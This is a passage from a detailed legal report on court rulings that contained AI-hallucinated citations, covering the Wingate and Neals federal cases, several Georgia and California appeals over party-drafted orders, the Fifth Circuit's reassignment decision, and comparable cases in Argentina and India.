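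On 28 July the state asked Judge Wingate to explain the errors and to put both versions of his opinion on the docket. According to Mississippi Today, its lawyers argued that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, would need a complete record. Wingate refused on 1 August. He called the errors "clerical" and relied on the part of Rule 60 that covers such errors. He added that neither side had asked him to lift or modify the restraining order. Mealey's *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (2025) reports that he found nothing requiring a court to preserve an opinion it had corrected.

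Wingate's corrected version also cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision, with volume and page numbers. Mississippi Today raised the problem on 28 July, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) repeated it two days later, both before Wingate refused to reopen the matter. The citation was still there when the Fifth Circuit heard the state's appeal. In October 2026 that court took the case away from Wingate. Nobody has established whether AI produced the citation.

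### The senator's questions

The lawsuits had produced no explanation for either set of errors. On 6 October 2025, Charles Grassley, the Iowa senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent nine questions to Wingate and eight to Neals and gave them a week to answer. He asked whether anyone in chambers had used generative AI on any version of the rulings, who had checked the drafts, what had caused each error, and whether the judges would put the originals back on the docket.

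In a letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) compared Wingate's refusal to explain his errors further with the treatment of a lawyer in *Lewis v. Entergy Mississippi*, another case assigned to him. On 3 September, a magistrate judge handling that case on referral from Wingate's court issued a show-cause order over a brief that cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer had to explain under oath how the errors had happened and what would prevent a repeat. Wingate had written a month earlier that his errors needed no further explanation.

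Grassley (2025) also made two errors in a letter to Neals. He complained that the replacement CorMedix opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, overlooking the footnote that did, and a note in the letter wrongly names Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case. These look like ordinary slips, and nobody has suggested that AI caused them.

The judges addressed their replies to Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, who passed them on to Grassley. Grassley published them on 23 October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the CorMedix decision without permission and without telling anyone, which broke both the chambers' policy and the law school's. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from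 the docket. Both judges wrote that their drafts normally go through several rounds of review, including a software check of citations, but that in each case someone had docketed an early draft by mistake before any of this review.

Outsiders could only guess whether AI had caused the errors. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told ABA Journal that summer that she was "almost certain" it had, because she had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case name or a quotation (her full remarks are in *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*). Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Mississippi Today that it might be virtually impossible to know. An unnamed source had told Reuters about AI use in Neals's chambers, but no similar account had emerged about Wingate's.

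The judges' replies are credible on the main point, that staff had used a chatbot, because neither judge had anything to gain by admitting it. They are weaker on the details, because nobody questioned the intern or the clerk in public and neither judge released the prompts or the AI output. The lawyers in *Lnu* and *Fivehouse* had also offered innocent explanations in writing, and did not concede that AI was, or might have been, involved until judges questioned them in person.

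The judges also left several of Grassley's questions unanswered. He had asked about AI use in the replacement rulings, but both judges described only the originals. He had asked what review each judge personally gave the draft, and neither wrote whether he had read it before it was issued. One law professor, quoted in a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, thought the explanations raised the question of "whether judges are regularly publishing draft opinions". Wingate's account of a skipped review explains how the nonexistent *Cousins* case got into the order of 20 July, but not why it was still in the version he signed two days later, after the state had warned him that the order was full of errors.

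### New rules in chambers

Both judges changed their procedures. Neals had told his staff and interns verbally not to use generative AI to research or draft rulings. He has put that ban in writing, and it will stay in place until the federal courts replace their interim AI guidance with permanent policies. He also said he had strengthened his review process but did not say how. Wingate, who did not announce a ban, now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft.

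Wingate's printing rule is crude, but it is probably the more useful of these measures. Nobody can print *Cousins* from Westlaw, and a reviewer with a printout of *Dang* has a fair chance of noticing that the defendants won. The rule would have helped less with the other errors in his order, because Westlaw printouts don't list the parties to a Mississippi lawsuit or the people who gave declarations in it. Catching those errors depends on the second clerk checking the draft against the docket, which Wingate's letter does not specifically require.

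Neals's intern broke a verbal ban on AI use and hid it, so a written ban might not have changed much. Concealed AI use leaves the same traces in a draft whether the ban is written or verbal, and only someone who reads the cited cases will find them. A written ban does remove the excuse of not having heard the rule.

Even a strict ban leaves some uses unclear. Neals distinguished generating text with AI from using ordinary research tools that now have AI built in, which he considered unavoidable. Both judges noted that their citation-checking software uses AI and that clerks are supposed to verify its results.

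Other chambers do not have to adopt these measures. In the Volokh Conspiracy post *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a commentator suspected that some district judges would add the necessary checks but that others, who delegate much of their work to clerks, would not. The post advised litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, since that is cheaper than an appeal.

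### How the corrections compare with an advocate's

In both cases, the judge's own chambers did not find the errors after issuing the ruling, and lawyers for the losing side reported them. In New Jersey, lawyers in another lawsuit had already noticed them. Opposing lawyers usually report the errors in a false brief too, but judges and their clerks also check briefs, whereas the parties are usually the only people checking a ruling once it is out. CorMedix had a large law firm and Mississippi had its attorney general. A prisoner or an asylum seeker without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice that the ruling misstated the outcome of *Intelligroup*.

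The largest difference is who decides how serious the error is. Wingate called his errors clerical, and later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to an error in legal reasoning or in the result. By that definition, nearly every fabricated citation in a brief would also be clerical. Sethi, the lawyer in *Lnu*, and Obembe, a litigant without a lawyer, made much the same argument about their invented authorities, but it helped neither of them.

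Sethi and Obembe went on to file more false material, and the Ninth Circuit concluded that Sethi knew his excuse was untrue. Nobody has shown that Wingate knew the same of his. But Wingate was ruling on his own excuse, whereas a judge assessing Sethi's had no stake in accepting it. Wingate also didn't need the label to fix the order, because Rule 54(b) already allowed him to revise it. The label did help him justify refusing the state's request for an explanation and a full record.

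Both judges wrote that they took the originals down so that people, especially litigants without lawyers, would not cite a flawed ruling in future cases. The Outlook Therapeutics episode suggests that the worry was sound. But the state had asked Wingate to restore his original as a superseded order, and labelling it clearly as superseded would have met most of the concern while keeping the text public. The clerks' offices keep copies under the courts' retention rules, but the public can read the originals mainly because defence lawyers in both cases had attached them to later filings. Wingate's replacement was more open than the refiled briefs in the Oregon winery case because it answered a public motion that listed the errors, but the backdated stamp and the missing original made the history harder to follow.

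Each judge reported taking "appropriate action" over the staff member's conduct but did not describe it. Neither reported any penalty for himself. Wingate accepted in his letter that it is his job to ensure the accuracy of the cases he cites, much as the Ninth Circuit had told Sethi, but no consequence followed. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for the kind of errors lawyers make, because ethics rules require them to work competently and diligently. In practice this is difficult because complaints about the merits of a ruling are excluded. Grassley, who had written that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people, ended by commending both judges for acknowledging their mistakes.

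One argument for treating judges and lawyers differently is that a lawyer who files an invented case may gain from it and a judge does not, so deterrence matters less for judges. Judges who feared punishment for every mistake might also become timid or reluctant to admit errors. These are decent reasons not to fine a judge, but much weaker reasons not to require a public explanation, which the lawyer in *Lewis* had to give before anyone had decided on a penalty.

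Self-correction was faster than appeal. Neals withdrew his opinion 23 days after issuing it and one day after Lichtman's letter. Wingate replaced his order in three days. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on the Mississippi case came 15 months after the restraining order, and CorMedix could not ordinarily have appealed until its case was over. Neals also withdrew his opinion without first asking whether the errors had affected the result. He later took the view that they had not, since he denied the motion again, and an appeal court applying the harmless-error rule might have left the June opinion in place with its false quotations.

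Neals reached the same conclusion without three of the authorities he had first cited for it. That may be because the shareholders' case was strong enough without them, or because a judge who has already decided a motion is inclined to decide it the same way again. The second opinion doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same judge wrote both opinions.

No one knows how often this happens. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew only anecdotally of judges acting on filings where AI use was in question and did not systematically track such cases nationally. It gave no count of faulty rulings. Outsiders learned of these two because defence lawyers filed their complaints publicly and kept copies. A judge who noticed an invented case unprompted and quietly replaced the ruling would leave very little evidence of the error.

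## Party-drafted orders that judges signed

The errors in the CorMedix and Mississippi rulings came from people who worked for the judges. A fabricated citation can also enter a ruling when an advocate writes the order and the judge signs it. The error is then the court's, and the losing party has to get it removed. Between June 2025 and June 2026, appeal courts in Georgia and California decided four such cases. Three of the losing parties got the order undone, but the fourth did not, because his own lawyer had written it.

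### Why judges sign drafts they did not write

A proposed order is a draft ruling that one side writes for the judge to sign. Sometimes the judge has already announced a decision at a hearing and wants a lawyer to put it in writing. The judge may also ask for a full draft with reasons, usually from the winning side, and sign it with or without changes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* notes that judges in many state courts commonly have lawyers draft orders. This saves time because the lawyer has already done the research and can turn a brief into an order far faster than the judge could write one. Defendants can benefit from the practice as well as prosecutors. In an earlier Georgia murder case, which FindLaw reproduces, the trial court adopted the defendant's own draft and granted him a new trial.

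The weakness of this practice is that a lawyer paid to persuade writes the draft. Much of the text, including the citations, comes from that side's brief. If the opponent did not challenge a case cited in the brief, nothing prompts the judge to look it up when it reappears in the draft. Once the judge signs, readers have no reason to doubt that the court found the case itself.

### Drafts by the winning side

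The earliest of the four decisions is the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which can lawfully replace delivering the papers only after a diligent search for the other person. The trial court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. After a hearing, the trial judge denied Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of those cases and named Lynch as the person who prepared it.

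On appeal, Shahid's lawyer pointed out the two invented cases. Lynch did not respond to this. Of the 15 citations in her brief, seven were to nonexistent cases and four were to real cases on other subjects.

On 30 June 2025 the court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The appeal judges held that the two nonexistent cases in the order were enough to rebut that presumption, because they could not meaningfully review an order with such a defect on its face. They did not ask whether real cases would have led to the same result.

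They also made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order, since their court cannot take evidence or settle disputed facts. They suspected AI, and said the share of bad citations in Lynch's brief (73%) was consistent with a general-purpose chatbot. That is weak evidence, because the error rate they compared it with came from tests of older models answering questions about courts' core rulings, not from counts of invented citations.

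The origin of the errors is much clearer in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), because the drafter admitted it. Payne followed Kenneth Herring from the scene of a traffic collision in 2019 and shot him, according to The Initial Report's *When False Law Became a Court Order* (2026). A jury convicted her of murder, and she received life plus 13 years. When Payne asked for a new trial, Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to write the State's briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it. Leslie did not verify the citations the software generated.

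In September 2025 the trial court denied the request in a 33-page order that was largely Leslie's work. The Supreme Court first counted nine citations in the order to cases that do not exist or do not support the point, and the count later rose to 11. Of the two additions, *Bryant v. State* appears not to exist, and *Hamm v. State* is real but does not support the claim it was cited for. Both had already appeared in the State's briefs.

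Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the justices themselves revealed the false citations. At the hearing in March 2026, they asked Leslie whether the citations had been in the draft order she gave the trial court. She replied that she did not believe so and that the order "was revised", implying that somebody at the trial court had added them. The justices ordered the State to produce the draft and all its correspondence with the trial court about it. *Appellant's Motion for Direct Supplemental Production*, by Payne's lawyers Fleischman and Steel (2026), describes an email in which Leslie sent the draft to the court and its staff attorney, who acknowledged receiving it. Leslie then accepted in an affidavit that the proposed order had contained unverified AI-generated citations. The district attorney had meanwhile apologised to the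 trial court for what Leslie had told the justices.

On 5 May 2026 the Supreme Court vacated the order. It told the trial court to issue a new one free of false citations and barred both sides from drafting it. Payne's conviction stands, and the justices did not rule on her argument that her trial lawyers had served her badly. Her request for a new trial returned to the trial court, which had denied it almost eight months earlier. The Initial Report listed the new ruling as still pending that month.

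Five weeks later the Court of Appeals of Georgia decided *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, which grew out of three discrimination suits by Black former principals. Their lawyer had drafted the trial court's order. Berman, in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the appeal court's list of the order's faults. The order applied the federal rules on dismissing a case, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one hallucinated case. Elletson (2026), in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*, reports that the court overturned the order and held the school district immune from some of the claims. The district therefore did better than Shahid or Payne, because it got a ruling on the law from the appeal court instead of a second attempt before the trial court.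 Neither Berman nor Elletson reports any finding that the lawyer had used AI, although the appeal court evidently assumed it.

### A draft by the losing side

The facts of the California case come from the state Court of Appeal's decision in *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026), usually shortened to *Campos*. Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of a dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. In a letter to Torres's lawyer, Bonar cited *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden* to support the claim that custody decisions depend on the emotional stability of the people involved. *Twigg* does not exist, and the page reference Bonar gave for it belongs to a criminal case. *Teegarden* is a real case, but it has a different date and reference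 and is about spousal support.

*Twigg* came from a Reddit article on pet custody by a blogger who was not a lawyer. A friend had sent the article to Munoz, and she repeated the citation in a declaration to the court. Torres's lawyer replied to the declaration without mentioning that the case did not exist.

In September 2024 a court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, ruled against Torres, making no visitation order, and told Torres's lawyer to write up the decision. The lawyer's draft gave *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as the law the court had applied, although that law was invented, and the court approved the draft as matching the oral ruling. The hearing has no transcript. The commissioner may have mentioned the two cases aloud, or the lawyer may have taken them from Munoz's declaration and Bonar's letter. Bonar said she could not recall whether anyone had argued them.

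Torres's side first objected to the cases more than a year later, while trying to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed because he had not filed an opening brief. Bonar called the accusation "baseless" and gave a date and two more reference numbers for *Twigg*, all false. When the court asked for a copy, she admitted that the case did not exist. She said she had assumed citations in the family court's record "had already been vetted". At the hearing, she conceded that AI tools might have supplied some of her false information.

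Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026) is named for this process. Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of the same court, argues that an invented case gains credibility with every official document it passes through, because each reader assumes the previous one checked it. Bonar's explanation fits this account, since she was relying on an order whose false law had originally come from her own side. Nobody traced *Twigg* further back than the blogger. AALRR, a California law firm, writes that a computer program made up the case law, but the court described only *Teegarden* as "apparently generated by AI".

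The appeal court held, citing *Shahid*, that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses the court's discretion. That applied here even though the commissioner might properly have weighed the same factors and reached the same result under real law. But the court upheld the order because Torres had forfeited the argument. His lawyer had drafted and submitted the text, had a duty to verify every citation in it, and had not alerted the court. The judges accepted that they could overlook the forfeiture but refused to, because that would excuse the lawyer's breach of duty.

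Like Shahid, Torres had no transcript, but the lack of one hurt him more. He also wanted the court to adopt a new test for pet custody, and the judges declined to consider it without a record of what the commissioner had heard. They added that a transcript might have shown that any error on that point was harmless. The order against him therefore remains in force, although the appeal court called the reasoning behind it an abuse of discretion.

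| Case | Who wrote the order | What the appeal court did | Result for the party that had lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* (Georgia, June 2025) | The winner's lawyer | Vacated it | A new hearing | $2,500 for the drafter, over her appeal brief |
| *Campos* (California, March 2026) | The loser's lawyer, at the court's direction | Upheld it | None | $5,000 for the winner's lawyer, nothing for the drafter |
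| *Payne* (Georgia, May 2026) | Mostly the prosecutor, who had won | Vacated it | A new ruling that neither side may draft | Six-month suspension from one court for the drafter |
| *Henry County* (Georgia, June 2026) | The winners' lawyer | Overturned it | Immunity from some claims | None reported |

### Who has to find the error

Together the decisions suggest that a party can complain about invented law in an order unless that party wrote it. Shahid succeeded despite raising the problem only on appeal. Payne succeeded even though the opinion records no objection from her lawyers before the justices raised the problem, and the State's briefs had contained *Bryant* and *Hamm* before the trial court ruled. The Supreme Court of Georgia did not discuss forfeiture.

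The rule is not fully settled. The California judges relied on Torres's silence as well as his lawyer's drafting, and one of their precedents was a case in which a party lost its objection by repeatedly failing to challenge the wording of a proposed order. On that reasoning, a California litigant who kept quiet while the opponent's draft went to the judge might also forfeit the argument. But the judges called the circumstances of *Campos* "highly unusual", so later courts could limit the decision to parties who drafted the order.

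There is a good argument for forfeiture when the complaining party has a lawyer. An objection before the judge signs needs only a page or two, while an appeal can take more than a year. Without the rule, a lawyer who noticed an invented case could say nothing, wait for the ruling, and raise the problem only if the client lost. Nobody suggested that Torres's lawyer had done this, but the lawyer had Bonar's letter before the hearing, and anyone who turned to the page it cited for *Twigg* would have found the criminal case.

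The argument is weaker as an account of why Torres in particular should lose. A lawyer told to write up someone else's decision is supposed to record it faithfully, including reasons the client dislikes. If the commissioner did rely on *Twigg* aloud, the lawyer could not leave it out, though a covering note would have been enough to raise the problem. The commissioner had the same chance to look the case up and a stronger duty to do so, because the commissioner's signature gave the order effect. The forfeiture also penalised the client for what the court described as the lawyer's breach. The court could have fined the lawyer and sent the order back, which would have acted as a deterrent and also removed the false law. It may have thought a dispute over a dog did not justify further proceedings. Its power to overlook a forfeiture would matter much more in a case about a child or a prison sentence.

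All four losing parties had lawyers, so none of these courts had to decide what to expect of someone without one. Above the Law's *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*, written about *Shahid*, had identified the danger that a busy judge will sign one side's draft when the other side has no lawyer and does not know enough to flag an invented case. California's general test is whether the party could have objected, and formally, anyone who had received the draft could have.

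How easily a person without a lawyer can catch an error depends on the kind of error. They could probably find out that *Bryant* does not exist, but would be much less likely to catch the misuse of *Hamm*. Bonar, a practising lawyer, assumed that somebody at the court had checked the citations, and a litigant without legal training has more reason to assume so. Some litigants may not see the draft in time to object. Fleischman and Steel say that Leslie's email went to the trial court and its staff attorney. They do not mention a copy to the defence, though one may have been sent.

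Requiring an unrepresented person to spot invented law in an opponent's draft would therefore be hard to defend. The false order would stand because the person least able to catch the error missed it, even though a lawyer wrote the order and a judge signed it. An unrepresented person who writes the draft is a closer case, since whoever chooses a citation can at least check that it exists.

One Georgia judge has put that duty in writing. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) requires anyone who uses AI on a brief or proposed order in his division, with or without a lawyer, to name the tool and certify under penalty of perjury that every citation exists and supports the point. He will not accept mistake, lack of technical skill or lack of time as an excuse. The certificate applies only to people who used AI, and nobody has alleged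 that Torres's lawyer did. A lawyer who copied an invented case from the other side's papers without using AI would not have to certify anything, but would still have the ordinary duty to check.

### Penalties for lawyers, advice for judges

Courts penalized only lawyers in these cases, and mostly for something other than drafting a false order. The court ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the most its rules allowed, because Lynch had requested legal fees in the appeal brief based on a nonexistent case and had not addressed the argument about the order. Bonar paid $5,000 for false citations in the appeal court, and the judges reported her to the State Bar. Torres's lawyer, who drafted the order, had not been sanctioned when AALRR wrote about the case.

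*Payne* was the only case in which the penalty clearly covered false citations in the trial court. The justices admonished Leslie and the district attorney's office for their filings in both courts. They suspended Leslie from practising before the Supreme Court of Georgia for six months and required 12 extra hours of training before she could return. Two justices dissented from admonishing the office, because the district attorney had already disciplined Leslie and promised new policies.

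No judge received a penalty, and no appeal court asked a judge to explain the signature. In *Payne* the justices asked the prosecution how a trial court's order had come to contain nine false citations. Institutional roles help explain this, since appeal courts review rulings and other bodies discipline judges. The justices noted that their decision did not affect any proceedings that Georgia's Judicial Qualifications Commission, which handles complaints against judges, might bring. Still, Leslie's answer at the hearing had pointed towards the trial court, so it was relevant to ask what had happened to the draft there. Her later affidavit largely settled that question.

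The appeal courts' comments about the judges were mild. In *Shahid*, the court was "troubled" by the citations in the order but offered the trial judge no advice. The *Payne* opinion "strongly" encouraged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, because a lawyer may have used AI to prepare them. In *Henry County*, the court that had decided *Shahid* called it "troubling" that a lawyer had submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of the errors. It reminded lawyers and lower courts of their responsibilities.

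The California judges went furthest. They held that the family court had erred, wrote that both the court and the parties must verify the citations in every order, and recommended that the state's judicial authorities consider rules on orders drafted by the parties. Eight days later they added a paragraph, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reproduces. Under a California standard in force since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should verify its output, including material that others prepare for them. The judges wrote that the standard apparently covered only judges who use AI themselves or whose staff do, and that checking counsel's drafts was "equally important". Mixon, in an article published the same day, read the same standard as covering an order that a lawyer drafts and submits.

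On the narrower reading, the standard covers only judges who use AI. No appeal court found that any of the four judges had used it, so the standard would have applied to none of these orders, including the 33 pages that a prosecutor had prepared with AI software in a murder case.

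## Appeals from judges' own AI errors

The Mississippi judge Henry Wingate had admitted that his law clerk used AI, so the appeal from his rulings shows more clearly than the cases on party-drafted orders how a higher court treats a judge's own AI error. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated his order blocking parts of the state's law on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in public education and sent the case back for a different judge to hear.

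### The order under appeal

The order that named invented plaintiffs was a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts a couple of weeks and which the losing side usually cannot appeal. In August 2025 Wingate followed it with a preliminary injunction, meant to last until he could hold a trial. The state appealed the whole injunction that September, but not the earlier order, according to Pittari (2025), in *Mississippi appeals injunction over enforcement of anti-DEI law to Fifth Circuit*.

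The injunction blocked only part of the law, including its ban on compulsory diversity training. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi's ban on diversity programs in public schools will remain blocked* reports that schools still could not give preferential treatment by race, sex, colour or national origin.

Robinson and Arrington trace the fabrications in the Fifth Circuit's opinion to the two versions of the July restraining order, and neither reports any in the August injunction. Wingate's letter about AI use also concerned only the restraining order, so nobody has established that AI was used in preparing the injunction the state was appealing.

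On 21 August 2026, the court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether the AI errors justified moving the case to another judge, according to *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026). At the hearing ten days later, the state's lawyer, Anthony Shults, supported the move. He objected less to the errors than to Wingate's refusal to explain them, according to Star Herald's *State argues Fifth Circuit should remand Mississippi's anti-DEI law case* (2026).

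Rob McDuff, representing the teachers and students, conceded that the matter was serious but told the judges that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the restraining order. He argued that the AI draft should not count because Wingate had decided before anyone wrote it. This is plausible, since judges often decide first and have a clerk write the reasons afterwards, but it is hard to check without the clerk's account.

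A Fifth Circuit judge asked why the court should keep an order with hallucinations in it, and whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. In a civil appeal, the party attacking a ruling normally has to show that an error did harm. The judge's second question came close to shifting that burden, so that the party defending the order would have to show the error was harmless.

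### What the court decided

Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Smith called the district court proceedings a "botch job" and Wingate's orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Accounts of the opinion suggest that the fabrications mattered most to the decision to assign a new judge, and that the injunction had separate legal faults.

Smith found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, according to Robinson. At the hearing, Shults had argued that Wingate skipped the analysis required for a facial challenge, which contests a law as written rather than its use against a particular person. Under the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a judge hearing a free-speech facial challenge must determine the full range of situations the law covers and weigh its unconstitutional applications against the rest. Shults also argued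 that the law regulates schools and their employees but not students, and that a state has some right to control what its teachers teach. McDuff replied that the law was so vague that it would silence students as well.

The court left the law's constitutionality to the next judge, but Arrington reports that Smith spent ten pages on how to read the law and which precedents to apply. Because the injunction had legal faults on these points as well as fabrications, the decision does not settle whether the fabrications alone would have been enough to vacate it.

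Smith also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". He offered this as a suspicion and made no finding. The suggestion that AI was responsible also weakens the suggestion of a policy agenda, because misstatements that a chatbot produced and nobody checked would be evidence of carelessness and only weak evidence of Wingate's politics.

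Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders the reassignment. So all three judges agreed on the outcome, but only two endorsed the criticism of Wingate and the instructions to his successor. In a three-sentence concurrence, Haynes added that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate, in line with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. At the hearing, she had asked whether the two sides could settle. McDuff was willing to negotiate, but Shults thought a settlement was unlikely.

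### Two tests for changing the judge

An appeals court that sends a case back normally returns it to the judge who decided it. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for when to send a case to a different judge and has avoided choosing between them, usually by applying both.

Under the stricter test, the appeal court asks whether the judge would have substantial difficulty putting aside views or findings it has rejected, whether a new judge is advisable to preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the effort wasted by changing judges would outweigh the gain in apparent fairness. Under the more lenient test, the court asks only whether the facts might reasonably cause an objective observer to question the judge's impartiality.

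Arrington reports that the panel found both tests met. On the stricter test, the appearance of justice is the easiest part to satisfy, given the backdated replacement order and Wingate's refusal to explain his errors. The waste was modest, because the parties were still exchanging evidence and Wingate had not yet held the non-jury trial. It is less obvious whether he could have put his earlier views aside. He corrected the order quickly, but the correction did not change the result and still cited the nonexistent *Cousins* case.

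The lenient test has a different problem. A careless judge can still be impartial, and a false list of plaintiffs favours nobody. An observer would have better grounds to doubt Wingate's impartiality when he refused to restore the original order, because he was ruling on a request about his own conduct.

Earlier reassignments rested on more familiar grounds, such as bias. In *United States v. Khan* (2021), a terrorism case on its second appeal, the Fifth Circuit reassigned the sentencing because the trial judge seemed "immovable" and had shown bias against the government's lawyers. Earlier that year the court had removed Judge Lynn Hughes from a professor's discrimination suit for failing to provide a fair and impartial forum. *Fifth Circuit Blasts Federal Judge Lynn Hughes for Bias* (Curriden, 2021) reports that it was the third time in three years that the court had removed Hughes from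 a case, and that federal appeals courts almost never remove judges. *Jackson Federation* extends reassignment to a judge who let false material into an order and then would not account for it.

Reassignment is not a sanction, and the court imposed none. Wingate, a federal judge for 41 years, keeps his office and his other cases. The published criticism is a kind of penalty, and its wording is harsher than in many orders against lawyers. But Sethi, the lawyer in *Lnu*, was suspended from practice before the Ninth Circuit for six months.

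### Who paid for the delay

The 15 months between the first restraining order and the appeal court's decision should not all be blamed on AI. An appeal against the August injunction might well have taken just as long if no clerk had used a chatbot. The court heard the case almost a year after the state appealed and ruled seven weeks later.

For those 15 months, the state could not enforce parts of a law its legislature had passed, because of orders that the appeal court later held to be legally unsound. The burden has now shifted to the teachers, students and parents who sued. *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (Bates, 2026) reports that the blocked parts can take effect, although no appeal court has decided whether they are constitutional. A school loses state funding until it complies if it is found to have violated the law twice and did not correct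 the first violation within 30 days, so administrators have good reason to be cautious.

The plaintiffs' lawyers can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal, or ask the new judge for another injunction on the terms Smith laid down. Either way, the plaintiffs will have to pay to reargue questions they had already won, though they did not write the faulty order.

### Argentina and India

In some appeals elsewhere, the judge's AI errors were not mixed with other legal errors. In 2025 a criminal appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, reviewed the conviction of a man sentenced to two and a half years for robbery. The trial judge's reasoning included a line in which a chatbot had evidently told its user that the section had been re-edited and was ready to copy and paste. The appeal court annulled the conviction without deciding whether the man was guilty. It ordered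 a new trial before a different judge and referred the trial judge's conduct to the province's highest court.

That leftover line made no false claim about the law or the facts, so it was not a hallucination. It proved that the judge had used a chatbot, but not how much of the reasoning came from the chatbot. The appeal court objected that it could no longer tell whether a judge had weighed the evidence. Under Argentine law, a judgment is not valid without a judge's reasoning, so this doubt was enough to annul the ruling even if every sentence in it was true.

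In the Indian case, a trial judge hearing a property dispute in the state of Andhra Pradesh appointed a lawyer to inspect the property, then rejected one side's objections to the lawyer's report, citing four judgments that do not exist. Asked to explain, the judge told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that the citations came from an AI tool, which the judge had trusted and was using for the first time. The High Court left the order in place because the judge had applied the right legal principle, and it advised caution in using AI.

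The Supreme Court of India took a much graver view in an interim order in February 2026, stating that a decision resting on nonexistent judgments was misconduct rather than an ordinary error in deciding a case. It barred the trial court from relying on the inspection report in the meantime and asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India for their views.

The two Indian courts disagree less than it seems, because the High Court considered whether the order was right, while the Supreme Court considered what kind of wrong the judge had committed. A judge can reach the correct result and still have behaved badly. In the US federal system, a fabricated citation in a ruling can avoid both kinds of review, because appeals courts disregard harmless errors and misconduct complaints cannot challenge the merits of a ruling.

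### Must a ruling fall if its reasons are invented?

American courts have long taken the same approach as the High Court. In *Jennings v. Stephens* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that federal appeal courts review judgments, not opinions, and can uphold a correct judgment that a trial judge reached for a bad reason. An objection to an inspection report that has no legal basis still has none if the judge who rejects it cites four invented cases. Cancelling the order gives the losing side months of delay on a point it will lose again, and that delay harms the winner, who did nothing wrong.

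A strict rule that any fabrication invalidates a ruling would also make it hard to match the remedy to the error. A long opinion may rest on 40 real authorities and include one invented case in a list of examples. A losing party with money would have a reason to search every adverse ruling for a trivial fabrication. Judges would have a stronger reason not to admit errors they discovered themselves if doing so meant starting again.

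However, a judge's reasons are often the only evidence that the judge made a decision at all. A test that requires proof of harm would require the losing party to show that a chatbot changed the result, but only the judge's chambers has access to the prompts, the drafts and the judge's thinking. In the US, Rule 65(d) also requires every injunction and restraining order, including the kind Wingate signed, to state the reasons why it issued. It is hard to see how a declaration from somebody who may not exist could count as a reason.

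Appeal courts also defer to trial judges on facts and matters of discretion because a trial judge has looked at the evidence and made a choice. If the stated basis for that choice is false, the appeal court may have no reason to defer to it. The Georgia appeal judges in *Shahid* reasoned similarly.

Another argument is that if appeal courts excuse all fabrications in rulings that look right, losing parties will stop spending money to find and report them, and the false text will stay in place.

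A new hearing adds little on a pure question of law, but a ruling that turned on evidence or discretion calls for a new decision, preferably by a different judge. A conviction like the one in Esquel needs a new decision because no appeal court can supply the missing judgment about whether the evidence proved guilt.

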